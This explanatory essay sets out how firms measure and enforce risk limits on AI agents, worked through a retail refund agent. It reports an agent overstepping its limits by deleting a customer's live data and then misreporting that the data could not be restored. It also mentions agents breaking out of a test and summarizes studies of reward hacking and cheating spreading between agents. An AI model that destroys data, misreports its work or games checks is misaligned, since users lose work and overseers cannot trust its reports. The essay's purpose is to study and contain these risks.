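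The labs can answer that outsiders also benefit. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within a decade, and a patient who dies waiting for a cure never agreed to a delay either. That is a serious reason to count the benefits as well as the harms, but it doesn't explain why a lab should be the one to weigh them. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praised the decision to shelve the model but found it very worrying that a private company had made it. Both labs now ask governments for rules on testing and the pace of development, which would take some of these decisions away from the labs.

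Liability could make a lab give more weight to outsiders' interests by making it pay for the harm it causes. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone would not be enough because the incentives are misaligned.

A lab may accept more risk than is good for society because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a lab with $100 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the lab's own expected loss is at most $100 million. A safeguard costing $200 million a year that removed the danger entirely would be well worth buying for society, but a lab that considered only its own expected losses would turn it down. California's law does little to change this,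 since it fines a developer at most $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework.

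## How can a firm test its tolerance before a serious incident?

When an agent causes damage, the firm responsible has to decide whether to keep the permissions that made the damage possible. Replit, which sells an AI agent that builds software, faced that decision in July 2025 after its agent deleted live data belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin. Amazon faced it after an outage in December 2025 and several more in March 2026.

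### What two companies changed

Until the deletion, Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production, according to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*. An agent that was supposed to be experimenting could therefore reach live data. The agent that deleted Lemkin's data wrongly told him he couldn't restore it. The app was only a demo and he got the data back, but he lost about 100 hours of work.

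Replit's chief executive said such a deletion "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reported that the company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring data, and developed a planning-only mode in which the agent can't touch live code. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify a production database. However, if the agent deletes a table from the development database, publishing the app deletes it from the production database too. Replit leaves the decision to publish to the user, who may not check for deletions first.

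The facts at Amazon are less clear. In December 2025, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending failed in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions. The Financial Times blamed AI, while Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access controls. Employees quoted in Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers involved hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

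In March 2026, journalists reported that Amazon had tightened approvals again after outages on its shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews for any change to 335 critical systems. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one of the outages involved such a tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Both accounts could be true if the two-review rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not AI was involved. The reset would then be evidence of Amazon's tolerance for outages in general.

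| Incident | What the firm allowed before | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent could reach live data while developing an app | Separate databases, and no direct changes by the agent to live data |
| Amazon's cloud business, December 2025 | AI tools had the engineer's permissions, with no second approval in this case | Mandatory peer review for production access |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | A single engineer's mistake could affect much of the site | Updated guidance, according to Amazon; two reviews on critical systems for 90 days, according to press reports |

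### Why the change is only partial evidence

A firm that tightens permissions by adding reviews slows its engineers down. Suppose peer review costs $300,000 a year and prevents a failure that would cost $10 million. A firm that judges by expected value should introduce the review if the yearly chance of failure is above 3%. If it believed the chance was 1% before an incident and 5% afterwards, it would introduce the review without having become less tolerant of failure.

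If journalists would treat a second failure as negligence, the same failure might cost $30 million, and the review would be worthwhile at a chance of just over 1%. That extra cost is real, but the firm is then reacting to the publicity as much as to the lost data. Alarm can also push managers into a rule that they drop a few months later, so a rule that lasts is better evidence of the firm's tolerance. Replit's restriction has lasted more than a year, though it is probably little burden now that the databases are separate. Amazon's reset was set to last 90 days, and any reviews it kept after that would be better evidence than the ones it first announced.

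Amazon said it had added the safeguards after the December outage "not because the event had a big impact (it didn't)". If that is true, Amazon objected more to how the failure happened than to the damage. But a company responding to bad press has an incentive to play down the damage. Fortune (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that an internal document on the March outages mentioned AI-assisted changes in an earlier version but not in the final one. OpenAI's pause after its agents broke out of a test is similarly hard for outsiders to interpret.

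A firm can get similar information earlier in four ways, which differ in how much is at stake. Scenario exercises are almost entirely hypothetical. A stop rule has real consequences once the agent crosses the threshold, and an insurance policy does once the firm signs it. A staged trial puts a small amount of money and a few customers at risk from the first day.

### Rehearsing the decision to stop

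In a scenario exercise, leaders work through an invented incident, and a facilitator gives them information in the order it would arrive in a real one. The retailer's exercise might begin at 2 p.m. on the Friday before Christmas. A fraud investigator has found 40 refunds, worth $12,000 in total, paid to people who all used the same odd sentence. Half an hour later, an engineer says the sentence has been circulating since Tuesday and the loss could be between $30,000 and $900,000. The agent reports that it can't cancel any of the payments. Switching it off would leave 6,000 customers waiting until Monday.

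At each stage, every leader privately writes down whether they would stop the agent. They discuss their answers only afterwards, because the first confident speaker may otherwise sway the others. The agent's report about the payments should be false, like the claim Replit's agent made, to test whether anyone checks it.

The facilitator can then change one fact and run the exercise again. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in the company's book on running reliable services, points out that the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm. For example, a contacts app might fail to load some profile pictures, or it might show one user's private contacts to another. Google's engineers thought the second fault would justify taking down the whole service. The retailer could replace the 40 wrong refunds with 40 cases of a customer seeing someone else's bank details, and find out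 which leaders change their answer.

The leaders should also draft a message to customers and decide who receives it. If they've agreed to keep the agent running but aren't willing to tell customers why, they may be accepting more risk than they could defend publicly.

The evidence for this method is indirect. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people's choices predicted their later choices of the same kind fairly well, and a rehearsed incident resembles a real one more closely than a question about a coin toss does. But in a rehearsal no customer is waiting for a refund, and a finance director can look responsible by switching off an imaginary agent without facing any consequences. The exercise will therefore probably make leaders seem more cautious than they are.

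The facilitator can make one part of the exercise real by asking the operations team, on a quiet morning, to switch off the actual agent for fifteen minutes and process refunds by hand. If nobody knows who is allowed to switch it off, or the employees who used to approve refunds have left, the retailer will have to tolerate more failures than its leaders chose in the exercise.

### A budget for errors

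A stop rule commits the firm to a response before it knows who will be embarrassed by it. Google's version starts with a target for the share of requests that a service should handle successfully. The remaining share is the error budget, the number of failures the service may have before releases halt:

error budget = (1 − target) × number of requests.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this to an online game that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks. A 99.9% target gives the game a budget of 0.1% of those requests, or 1,000 errors. If the game exceeds its budget over the preceding four weeks, its team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the game is back within its target. If a single incident causes more than 200 errors, a fifth of the budget, the team must write a review and make at least one top-priority repair.

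If the retailer's agent decides 200,000 refunds in four weeks, the same target allows 200 wrong decisions, which would cost $12,000 at an average of $60 each. A target of 99.99% would allow only 20 and save $10,800, so on financial grounds the retailer should pay no more than that for the improvement. Google uses the same reasoning to choose its targets. It treats a target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because making a service far more reliable than necessary wastes chances to add features. Suppose the agent makes only 20 wrong decisions in four weeks, leaving most of the budget unused, and managers still won't let it handle larger refunds. Either they tolerate fewer than the 200 they agreed to, or they are worried about something the budget doesn't count.

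The retailer would have to adapt Google's rule in two ways. The rule, as set out in Thurgood's policy, halts changes to the software because changes cause roughly 70% of outages. An agent can start to fail without any such change, for instance when fraudsters learn a new trick, so the retailer's rule should also bring back human approval. It should also set separate budgets for different kinds of failure, since exposing 200 customers' bank details is far more serious than issuing 200 wrong refunds of $20.

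The rule is unreliable when the error budget is small. A shop with 2,000 refunds in four weeks would have a budget of two errors. If errors are independent, an agent with half the permitted error rate would exceed the budget by chance in about 8% of four-week periods, or roughly once a year. An agent with twice the permitted rate would stay within the budget in about 24% of periods.

Firms that set such targets seem to respond when they miss them. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) reported a survey in which 90% of respondents with targets took some action after a miss. For 73%, this included an internal, nondisciplinary response, which could mean anything from a freeze to a meeting. Only 12% reviewed their targets after exceeding an error budget, and 12% had set their strictest target at 100%, which leaves no error budget. The survey is weak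 evidence that firms actually halt releases, because respondents described their own conduct and Google, which recommends the method, helped produce the report.

Google's engineers say the rule can be hard to obey. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, calculated that an outage that used up a month's budget in one day would freeze releases for a month, and conceded that this "may not be acceptable". If developers keep working during the freeze, their changes pile up and cause a run of failures when it ends. The retailer would have a similar problem with a queue of unpaid refunds. Hilton and colleagues suggested giving product managers a few "silver bullets", each of which overrides a freeze for one critical feature. Using one counts as a failure and requires a review. In a worked example from Google Cloud, an outage uses 70% of a 30-day budget and background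 errors use the rest, but the policy can still allow releases if engineers judge the fault rare enough or adequately fixed.

The retailer can learn a lot about its tolerance from these exceptions. If managers override three of the first four halts, they tolerate more errors than the budget allows, and the overrides record who decided this and why. *Engineering Error Budgets*, from the software company GitLab, quotes Google's claim that an error budget "removes the politics" from negotiations over risk. Some of the politics probably moves to deciding what counts as an error. Thurgood has separate rules for miscategorized errors and sends disputes to the chief technology officer.

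A generous error budget may not run out for years, and until it does, the firm learns only what its managers were willing to sign. The retailer could start with a budget of 50 errors instead of 200, so that the first halt comes in an ordinary month and does little harm. In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026) recommends a budget that instead limits how much an agent may do and how fast. This contains the damage from a runaway agent, but a busy agent can reach the limit without making mistakes, so reaching it reveals little about the firm's tolerance for errors.

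### What the firm would pay to pass on the loss

A decision about insurance can show how reluctant the retailer is to bear a loss. Suppose an insurer offers to fully cover the refund agent's possible $50 million failure for $1 million a year. If the retailer believes the yearly chance of failure is 1%, the cover would pay out an average of $500,000 a year. Under the exponential formula, a retailer with an R of $20 million would pay up to $2.12 million a year for the cover, while one with an R of $100 million would pay only $0.65 million. Buying at $1 million would imply an R below about $39 million, and declining would imply a higher R. The board whose past decisions put its R between $21 million and $31 million should therefore buy the cover.

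Beliefs also affect this choice, since a retailer that put the chance at 3% should buy insurance whatever its R. The choice of deductible, the part of each loss that the retailer pays itself, can help separate its beliefs from its risk tolerance. Suppose raising the deductible from $100,000 to $1 million would save $150,000 a year. The retailer would then bear up to $900,000 more of each loss, so the higher deductible is worthwhile if it expects fewer than one large incident every six years. Risk aversion hardly affects a choice about sums this small, so the choice mostly reveals how often the retailer expects such incidents. The insurer's price is also informative, because the insurer will lose money if its estimate is too low.

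In 2026, though, the retailer might struggle to get a useful quote. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026, the organization that drafts standard American liability policies introduced three optional exclusions for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes all three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

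A wrong refund is none of those things, so the retailer's insurance against hacking and computer failure matters more. Insurers that sell such policies were mostly clarifying their wording in August rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies usually require a security event such as unauthorized access, and an agent that pays the wrong people is using access the retailer gave it. Some insurers may decide that an agent's costly decision isn't a cyber loss if the agent was working as designed.

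A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained a policy in February 2026 so that its agents could be, in its words, "insured, just like any other employee". The policy depends on a certification called AIUC-1. The company that writes the AIUC-1 standard also runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It therefore has a reason to certify leniently, though it also loses money when a certified agent fails.

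Insurers find coverage for agents hard to price because they have few past claims to study and one fault can produce thousands of identical claims at once. A high premium may therefore reflect the insurer's uncertainty, and a retailer that refuses to pay it hasn't necessarily shown much appetite for risk.

What firms say they would pay for insurance is a less reliable guide than how they respond to an actual offer of a policy. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, surveyed 600 businesses in February 2025, all of which used generative AI and had recently bought insurance. More than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for cover against its risks, a figure the association called surprisingly high. A more useful finding is that firms that had suffered severe AI failures wanted cover more, while frequent minor failures did not necessarily increase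 demand. This is what one would expect from firms that can tolerate frequent small errors but fear a large one.

A firm that keeps running its agent under an insurance policy that excludes AI has agreed to bear the loss only if it knows about the exclusion. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's view that many companies have lost cover without realizing it. Kenneally runs a business that sells evidence to insurers, so she benefits from this concern, but the Geneva Association also found that over 60% of medium-to-large firms believed their existing policies covered generative AI. The retailer can cheaply test its tolerance by asking its insurance broker which of three hypothetical agent failures the current policy would cover, telling the directors the answer, and recording whether they buy more cover, restrict the agent or do nothing.

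A firm can also test its tolerance through contracts with suppliers and customers. Providers of generative AI usually disclaim liability, which leaves it with the business that serves the customer. The retailer could ask its provider for an indemnity, a promise to pay for losses the agent causes, and see how much it would give up to get one. The retailer could also promise $20 to every customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. A manager who believes there will be ten such customers a month should readily agree to this, so hesitation may mean the manager expects far more.

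### Letting the agent make small mistakes

Engineers often look for faults in a new release by trying it on a small part of a service's normal workload, which they call canarying. A firm can also use such a trial to study how its managers respond to errors. The retailer might let the agent decide 5% of claims under $50 and give employees a day to cancel each payment. Someone checks a random sample of payments and refusals. The responsible manager receives every error found and chooses whether to leave it, correct it, narrow the agent's permissions or stop the agent. Before the trial, the managers write down how they expect to respond.

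If the agent gets 3 in every 1,000 decisions wrong, the 5,000 that the checker reviews should include about 15 errors. An invented set of results shows what the retailer might learn.

| Error | Number | What managers said they would do | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid a claim made slightly too late | 9 | Correct every one | Left 8, corrected 1 |
| Paid the same claim twice | 4 | Narrow permissions after the second | Corrected all 4, left permissions alone |
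| Refused a valid claim | 2 | Stop the agent after the first | Required approval for refusals after the second |

These managers tolerated more of every kind of error than they had said they would. They still cared most about refusals, as they had said, and would probably accept a looser limit on late claims without much argument. The retailer should correct refusals the same day whatever the managers decide, since those customers never agreed to take part. It should count only changes to the agent's permissions as evidence that the managers tolerate refusals.

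Because the managers' reactions have real consequences, they are better evidence than interview answers, but the stakes are small. Ignoring a $40 mistake reveals almost nothing about how a manager would react to a $50 million one. A fault that appears once in 100,000 refunds also has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a trial of 5,000, so the failure the directors fear most probably won't occur during the trial.

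Managers may also be unusually alert because they know someone is recording their reactions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. The retailer should therefore continue the trial after managers have got used to it, and log whether the manager opened each error report. Otherwise it could conclude that a manager was willing to accept an error when the manager had not read the report.

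Google says its teams argue about the size and length of such a trial, and warns that the result may depend on who negotiates best. The retailer should write down beforehand what would justify moving from 5% of claims to 50%. It should also keep the employees who approve refunds until the 50% stage is over, so that its managers can still choose to stop the agent.

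## How does a risk appetite become limits on an agent?

Once the retailer has some idea of how many errors its leaders will accept, it has to turn that into settings for which claims the refund agent may pay without approval, up to what amount, and how many in a day. A bank does something similar when it divides the total risk its board will accept among business lines. But a bank can tell the head of a business line her limit and expect her to keep to it, whereas the retailer has to build the agent's limits into software.

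### What an agent can do and what it may do

Firms often make people ask permission for things they could do alone. A clerk who knows how to pay a $10,000 invoice may still need a manager's signature. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction between ability and permission to AI agents at ExxonMobil, where they work. They rate a system's capability from C1 to C5, then choose one of five Allowed Autonomy Levels, which can be lower than the capability rating but not higher.

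| Level | What the agent may do | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out a single task when a person calls it | Looks up an order when an employee asks |
| A2 | Give advice, which people act on | Recommends paying or refusing a claim |
| A3 | Carry out several steps under supervision, if a person approves them or can reverse or mitigate them | Pays claims that an employee can cancel for 24 hours |
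| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, without approval of each action | Pays claims up to $500 and refers the rest |
| A5 | Run an operation under policies that people authorized beforehand | Handles every claim under a policy the board approved |

A firm starts at the highest level the system's capability permits and asks whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the firm moves down a level and asks again. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

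Zheng and colleagues rely on ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires to determine what risk is acceptable, and suggest that other firms use their own process. The levels are therefore a way to apply a risk appetite that a firm already has. A retailer that hasn't decided how many wrong payments it would accept won't be able to say whether an agent's risk is acceptable.

ExxonMobil runs two of its systems one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and complete whole repairs alone (C4), but a bad repair could corrupt other data, so a person supervises it (A3). The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3) but only gives advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues say A2 would also have been viable for the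 first system, so two careful reviewers could choose different levels. They report no error counts for either system, so the examples don't show whether the levels prevent harm.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs all the work, an approver steps in only when a decision is risky, and an observer can do little except watch or shut the agent down. The retailer can't apply these roles directly because the paper defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for a refund agent is the customer. Customers shouldn't approve their own refunds, so the retailer would have to assign the roles to its employees.

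The two schemes also differ on weak agents. Feng and colleagues think developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability, so a mediocre agent could work alone on a simple task. This approach seems more useful for refunds than a ceiling based on capability. If the retailer let a mediocre agent pay up to 50 claims a day, each for $10 or less, it could never lose more than $500 a day.

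Neither set of levels includes amounts of money. An agent that may pay up to $500 without approval and one that may pay up to $50,000 could both be at A4.

### Can a firm add up risk scores?

Other schemes assign an agent to a risk tier by scoring its features. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score twelve features from 1 to 3, including how easily people can reverse the agent's actions and how sensitive its data is. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, where it may need the board's approval. This prevents many low scores from hiding one serious danger. They also calculate an average, which they say separates low-risk agents from medium-risk ones, but it has no effect because an agent with nothing above 1 averages exactly 1, and a single 2 already makes an agent medium risk.

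The rule also makes the tier depend heavily on individual judgments. ARC's rubric gives full authority to execute transactions a 3, which would put the refund agent in the highest tier. But in Liu and colleagues' example, an agent that executes payments and claims scores 1 for authority to act, the same as an agent that can only read or advise. The payments agent ends up rated medium risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective.

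Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for financial institutions:

score = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools.

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tools term adds a weight for each tool the agent has, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer, up to a total of 20. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 (75% of the maximum) are in the top tier, and those that score below 15.2 (40%) are in the bottom tier.

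Impact and autonomy are ordinal scores, which means that a higher number indicates more of something but not how much more. Multiplying by autonomy treats an agent at level 5 as five times as dangerous as one at level 1, and the paper gives no evidence for that. Renumbering the top autonomy level from 5 to 6 would keep the levels in the same order but raise the highest possible score to 44 and the threshold for the top tier to 33. One of the paper's imaginary agents, which reports on a bank's capital, has an autonomy of 4 and a score of 29, so it would drop out of the top tier although nothing about it had changed.

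The formula also partly counts autonomy twice, because the paper's benchmark for an impact of 10 is an agent that acts without a person's confirmation.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that tools can't lift an agent out of the bottom tier if its other scores contribute very little. They say they prove that a large number of tools can never raise any agent's tier by itself, but their proof doesn't cover every agent. For example, an agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 scores 12.6 without tools, which puts it in the bottom tier. Sixteen tools that only read internal data would raise its score to 15.8 and put it in the middle tier.

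The scheme was tested in a simulation of 17 invented agents. When one agent was made to fail, the software blocked the six others that depended on it, as the blocking rule guarantees. None of the agents had losses to compare with its score, so the simulation can't validate the formula. A test of the formula would check whether agents in the top tier go on to cause larger losses than the rest.

The refund agent has an autonomy score of 4, two tools for reading internal data and one for irreversible payments, so it would be in the middle tier at any impact score from 6 to 10, but ARC's rubric puts it in the highest tier. Raising its cap from $500 to $5,000 might not change either tier. Tiers can help a firm with hundreds of agents decide which to examine first, but the retailer needs to set its limits using probabilities and dollars, which it can meaningfully multiply.

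### From the board's figures to the agent's settings

Suppose the refund agent handles 200,000 refunds a year, averaging $80 each, and gets 0.5% of them wrong. Those 1,000 wrong payments cost $80,000 a year. The board accepts up to $250,000 a year in routine losses and no single event that costs more than $1 million.

Losing $250,000 would take 3,125 wrong payments of $80 each, or about 1.6% of refunds. The agent's error rate is less than a third of that, so routine losses don't justify keeping human approval.

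The error rate is little help with the $1 million limit, because one fault could affect every refund. The retailer needs to know the most it could lose before someone stops the agent:

largest loss = refunds per day × cap on each refund × days until someone stops the agent.

The agent handles about 548 refunds a day. If it may pay up to $500 on each, a fault that made it pay the maximum every time could cost $274,000 a day. The loss would be nearer $230,000 if every customer was owed the usual $80, but the higher figure is safer for setting a limit.

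If an employee reviews the payments every day, the loss stays well within the board's $1 million limit. With a weekly review, it could reach $1.9 million. The loss would reach the limit after about 3.6 days, so a team that reviews payments on Friday and again on Monday stays just within it, at $822,000. Over a three-day holiday weekend, with no review until Tuesday, the loss could reach $1.1 million, so someone would have to review payments during the weekend to stay within the limit.

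This fault should be easy to spot, because the average refund would jump from $80 to $500. If the agent instead paid invalid claims at ordinary prices, the fault would be harder to notice, but losses would be at most $44,000 a day and would take over three weeks to reach $1 million.

Both calculations assume an ordinary number of claims. If fraudsters shared a trick that made the agent pay every time, they might send 5,000 claims in a day and take $2.5 million before the evening review. The retailer can prevent this by also capping the agent's daily volume.

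| Limits on the agent | Largest loss with daily review | Largest loss with weekly review |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per refund, with 548 claims a day | $274,000 | $1.9 million |
| $500 per refund, with 5,000 claims a day | $2.5 million | $17.5 million |
| The same, with a cap of 1,000 refunds a day | $500,000 | $3.5 million |
| The same, with a cap of $100,000 a day | $100,000 | $700,000 |

A cap on total dollars works much better than a cap on the number of refunds, because the agent normally pays far less than $500 per refund. It pays out about $44,000 on an ordinary day, so a $100,000 daily cap would rarely block refunds, and even a week-long fault would stay within the board's limit. The cap would cause some delay after Christmas. If 1,500 customers a day were owed $80 each, employees would have to handle about 250 of the claims. The retailer should decide in advance whether to raise the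 cap in those weeks, because a manager with a long queue will want to raise it.

The payment system should enforce the caps, because a fault or a fraudster's trick could make the agent ignore an instruction to stay within them. The $500 cap should also apply to the total paid on each order, or the agent could pay a $2,000 claim in four parts.

Under the board's two limits, five events in one year could cost $200,000 each, or $1 million in total, without any of them exceeding the limit for a single event. The board needs to either count such events towards the $250,000 or set a limit on their yearly total. It also needs a separate limit on refusals of valid claims, which save the retailer money and so don't appear in any of these figures.

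### When several agents share a fault

Suppose the retailer runs four such agents, one for each of its brands, all on the same model. Each handles 548 refunds a day, with a cap of $500 per refund and no daily cap. With daily review, each agent is well within the $1 million limit. But a fault in the model could affect all four on the same day and cost up to $1.1 million.

Average losses would not show this danger. If each agent has a 2% chance each year of one such day, the four together lose an average of about $22,000 a year, whether or not they fail together. But the chance of losing over $1 million in one day rises from close to zero if they fail independently to 2% a year if they always fail together.

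The retailer should therefore apply the $1 million limit to the combined loss from all agents that could fail for the same reason. A daily cap of $100,000 on each of the four would keep their combined loss to $400,000 a day. The retailer could also install each new version of the model for one brand first, so that a faulty version would reach only one agent at first. That wouldn't help against a fraudster's trick that already worked on all four.

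Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's map of dependencies between agents would help if one agent passed bad data to the next. But the map links agents only when one uses another's output, so it might not show a fault in a model they share. In their simulation, three other top-tier agents kept running after the first one failed. If all four had shared a faulty model, those three would have kept making the same mistake. The retailer should therefore also record which agents share a model, a supplier or a set of instructions.

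Agents can also copy bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents that saw a cheat labeled as rejected still copied it. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

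Refund agents may behave differently, but they could copy mistakes in a similar way if they use one another's past decisions as precedents. If so, the retailer should delete a wrong payment from the shared record instead of just marking it as wrong, and restart any agent that has read it.

The retailer can do this because it controls all four agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this situation from one where agents from several organizations interact and no single firm controls them all. If customers begin to use their own AI agents to claim refunds, the retailer will be able to restrict only its side of the exchange.

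### Comparing a limit with a measured failure rate

A firm choosing a model for a new agent has no error rate of its own yet, so it may look for published tests. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

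These figures can be compared directly with the retailer's limit of 1.6% only if every cheat is a wrong refund of $80. In that case, a rate of 0.8% would cost $128,000 a year, and 8.0% would cost $1.28 million. Some results would still be too imprecise to show whether a model meets the limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, or $192,000 to $1.25 million a year. Because the limit falls within that interval, a cautious retailer would use the upper figure.

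The direct comparison is wrong mainly because the test and the limit measure different things. An agent that misreads the returns policy pays a wrong refund without cheating. An agent that follows a fraudster's hidden instructions hasn't necessarily cheated either. Gray Swan measures that weakness in a separate test, where Google's newest models were among the strongest. A test scenario also has to offer some way to cheat, which most refund claims probably don't. But fraudsters will keep looking for weaknesses that no tester thought of.

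Instructions can also change the result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises. Stern warnings and a list of prohibited behavior reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A published rate therefore describes a model working under particular instructions, and the retailer's rate may differ because it will write its own.

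Test results differ partly because some testers detect cheating better than others. An earlier US government audit found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the benchmark Kouremetis used, while he found it in 37.1% of successful attempts made without warnings. The different denominators can hardly explain such a large gap. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, treats its rates as minimums because the automated monitor may miss some cases. Those rates included 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

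Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving in real use, 121 of them severe. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports without knowing how often people used the agents. The retailer could still use them to find failures worth testing for.

The retailer can use the published rates to rule out a model that cheats in most runs, but it has to measure its own error rate to know whether it is within its limit. It could check a random 1,000 refunds each month. At the current rate of 0.5%, it should find about 5 errors, and at the limit of 1.6%, about 16. If it treats 10 or more as a breach, chance will cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the agent is at the limit, the check will miss it in about 5% of months. These figures assume that errors are independent, so the retailer still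 needs its caps for faults that affect every refund.

### When to change the limit

A new model makes the old error rate unreliable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's conclusion that cheating is "substantially shaped" by how a developer trains a model, so a more capable model needn't be more honest. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, but another update could raise the rate. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as its underlying model changed and reinstate it only after new tests. The retailer could instead move its agent down to A2 for a few weeks, so that it recommends refunds and employees pay them. Either way, the retailer has to know when the model changes, so it should ask its supplier for notice or check the version itself.

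A new tool can make the existing caps incomplete. If the retailer lets its agent issue gift cards, a $100,000 cap on refunds won't cover them. ARC calls for a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. Growth can have a similar effect even if no one reconfigures the agent. If the number of refunds doubled, an agent with only the $500 cap could lose $548,000 a day instead of $274,000.

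A single breach of the monthly limit may be bad luck, but two in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand pairs of months. After the second, the retailer should restrict the agent before looking for the cause. It may find that the agent now gets 2% of refunds wrong and that nobody can fix the problem cheaply. Those errors would cost $320,000 a year, which the board might reasonably accept from an agent that saves $2 million. The board should make that decision itself and record the measured error rate and its reasons along with the new limit. Otherwise, nobody could later tell its decision from Credit Suisse's habit of raising a limit because a client had exceeded it.
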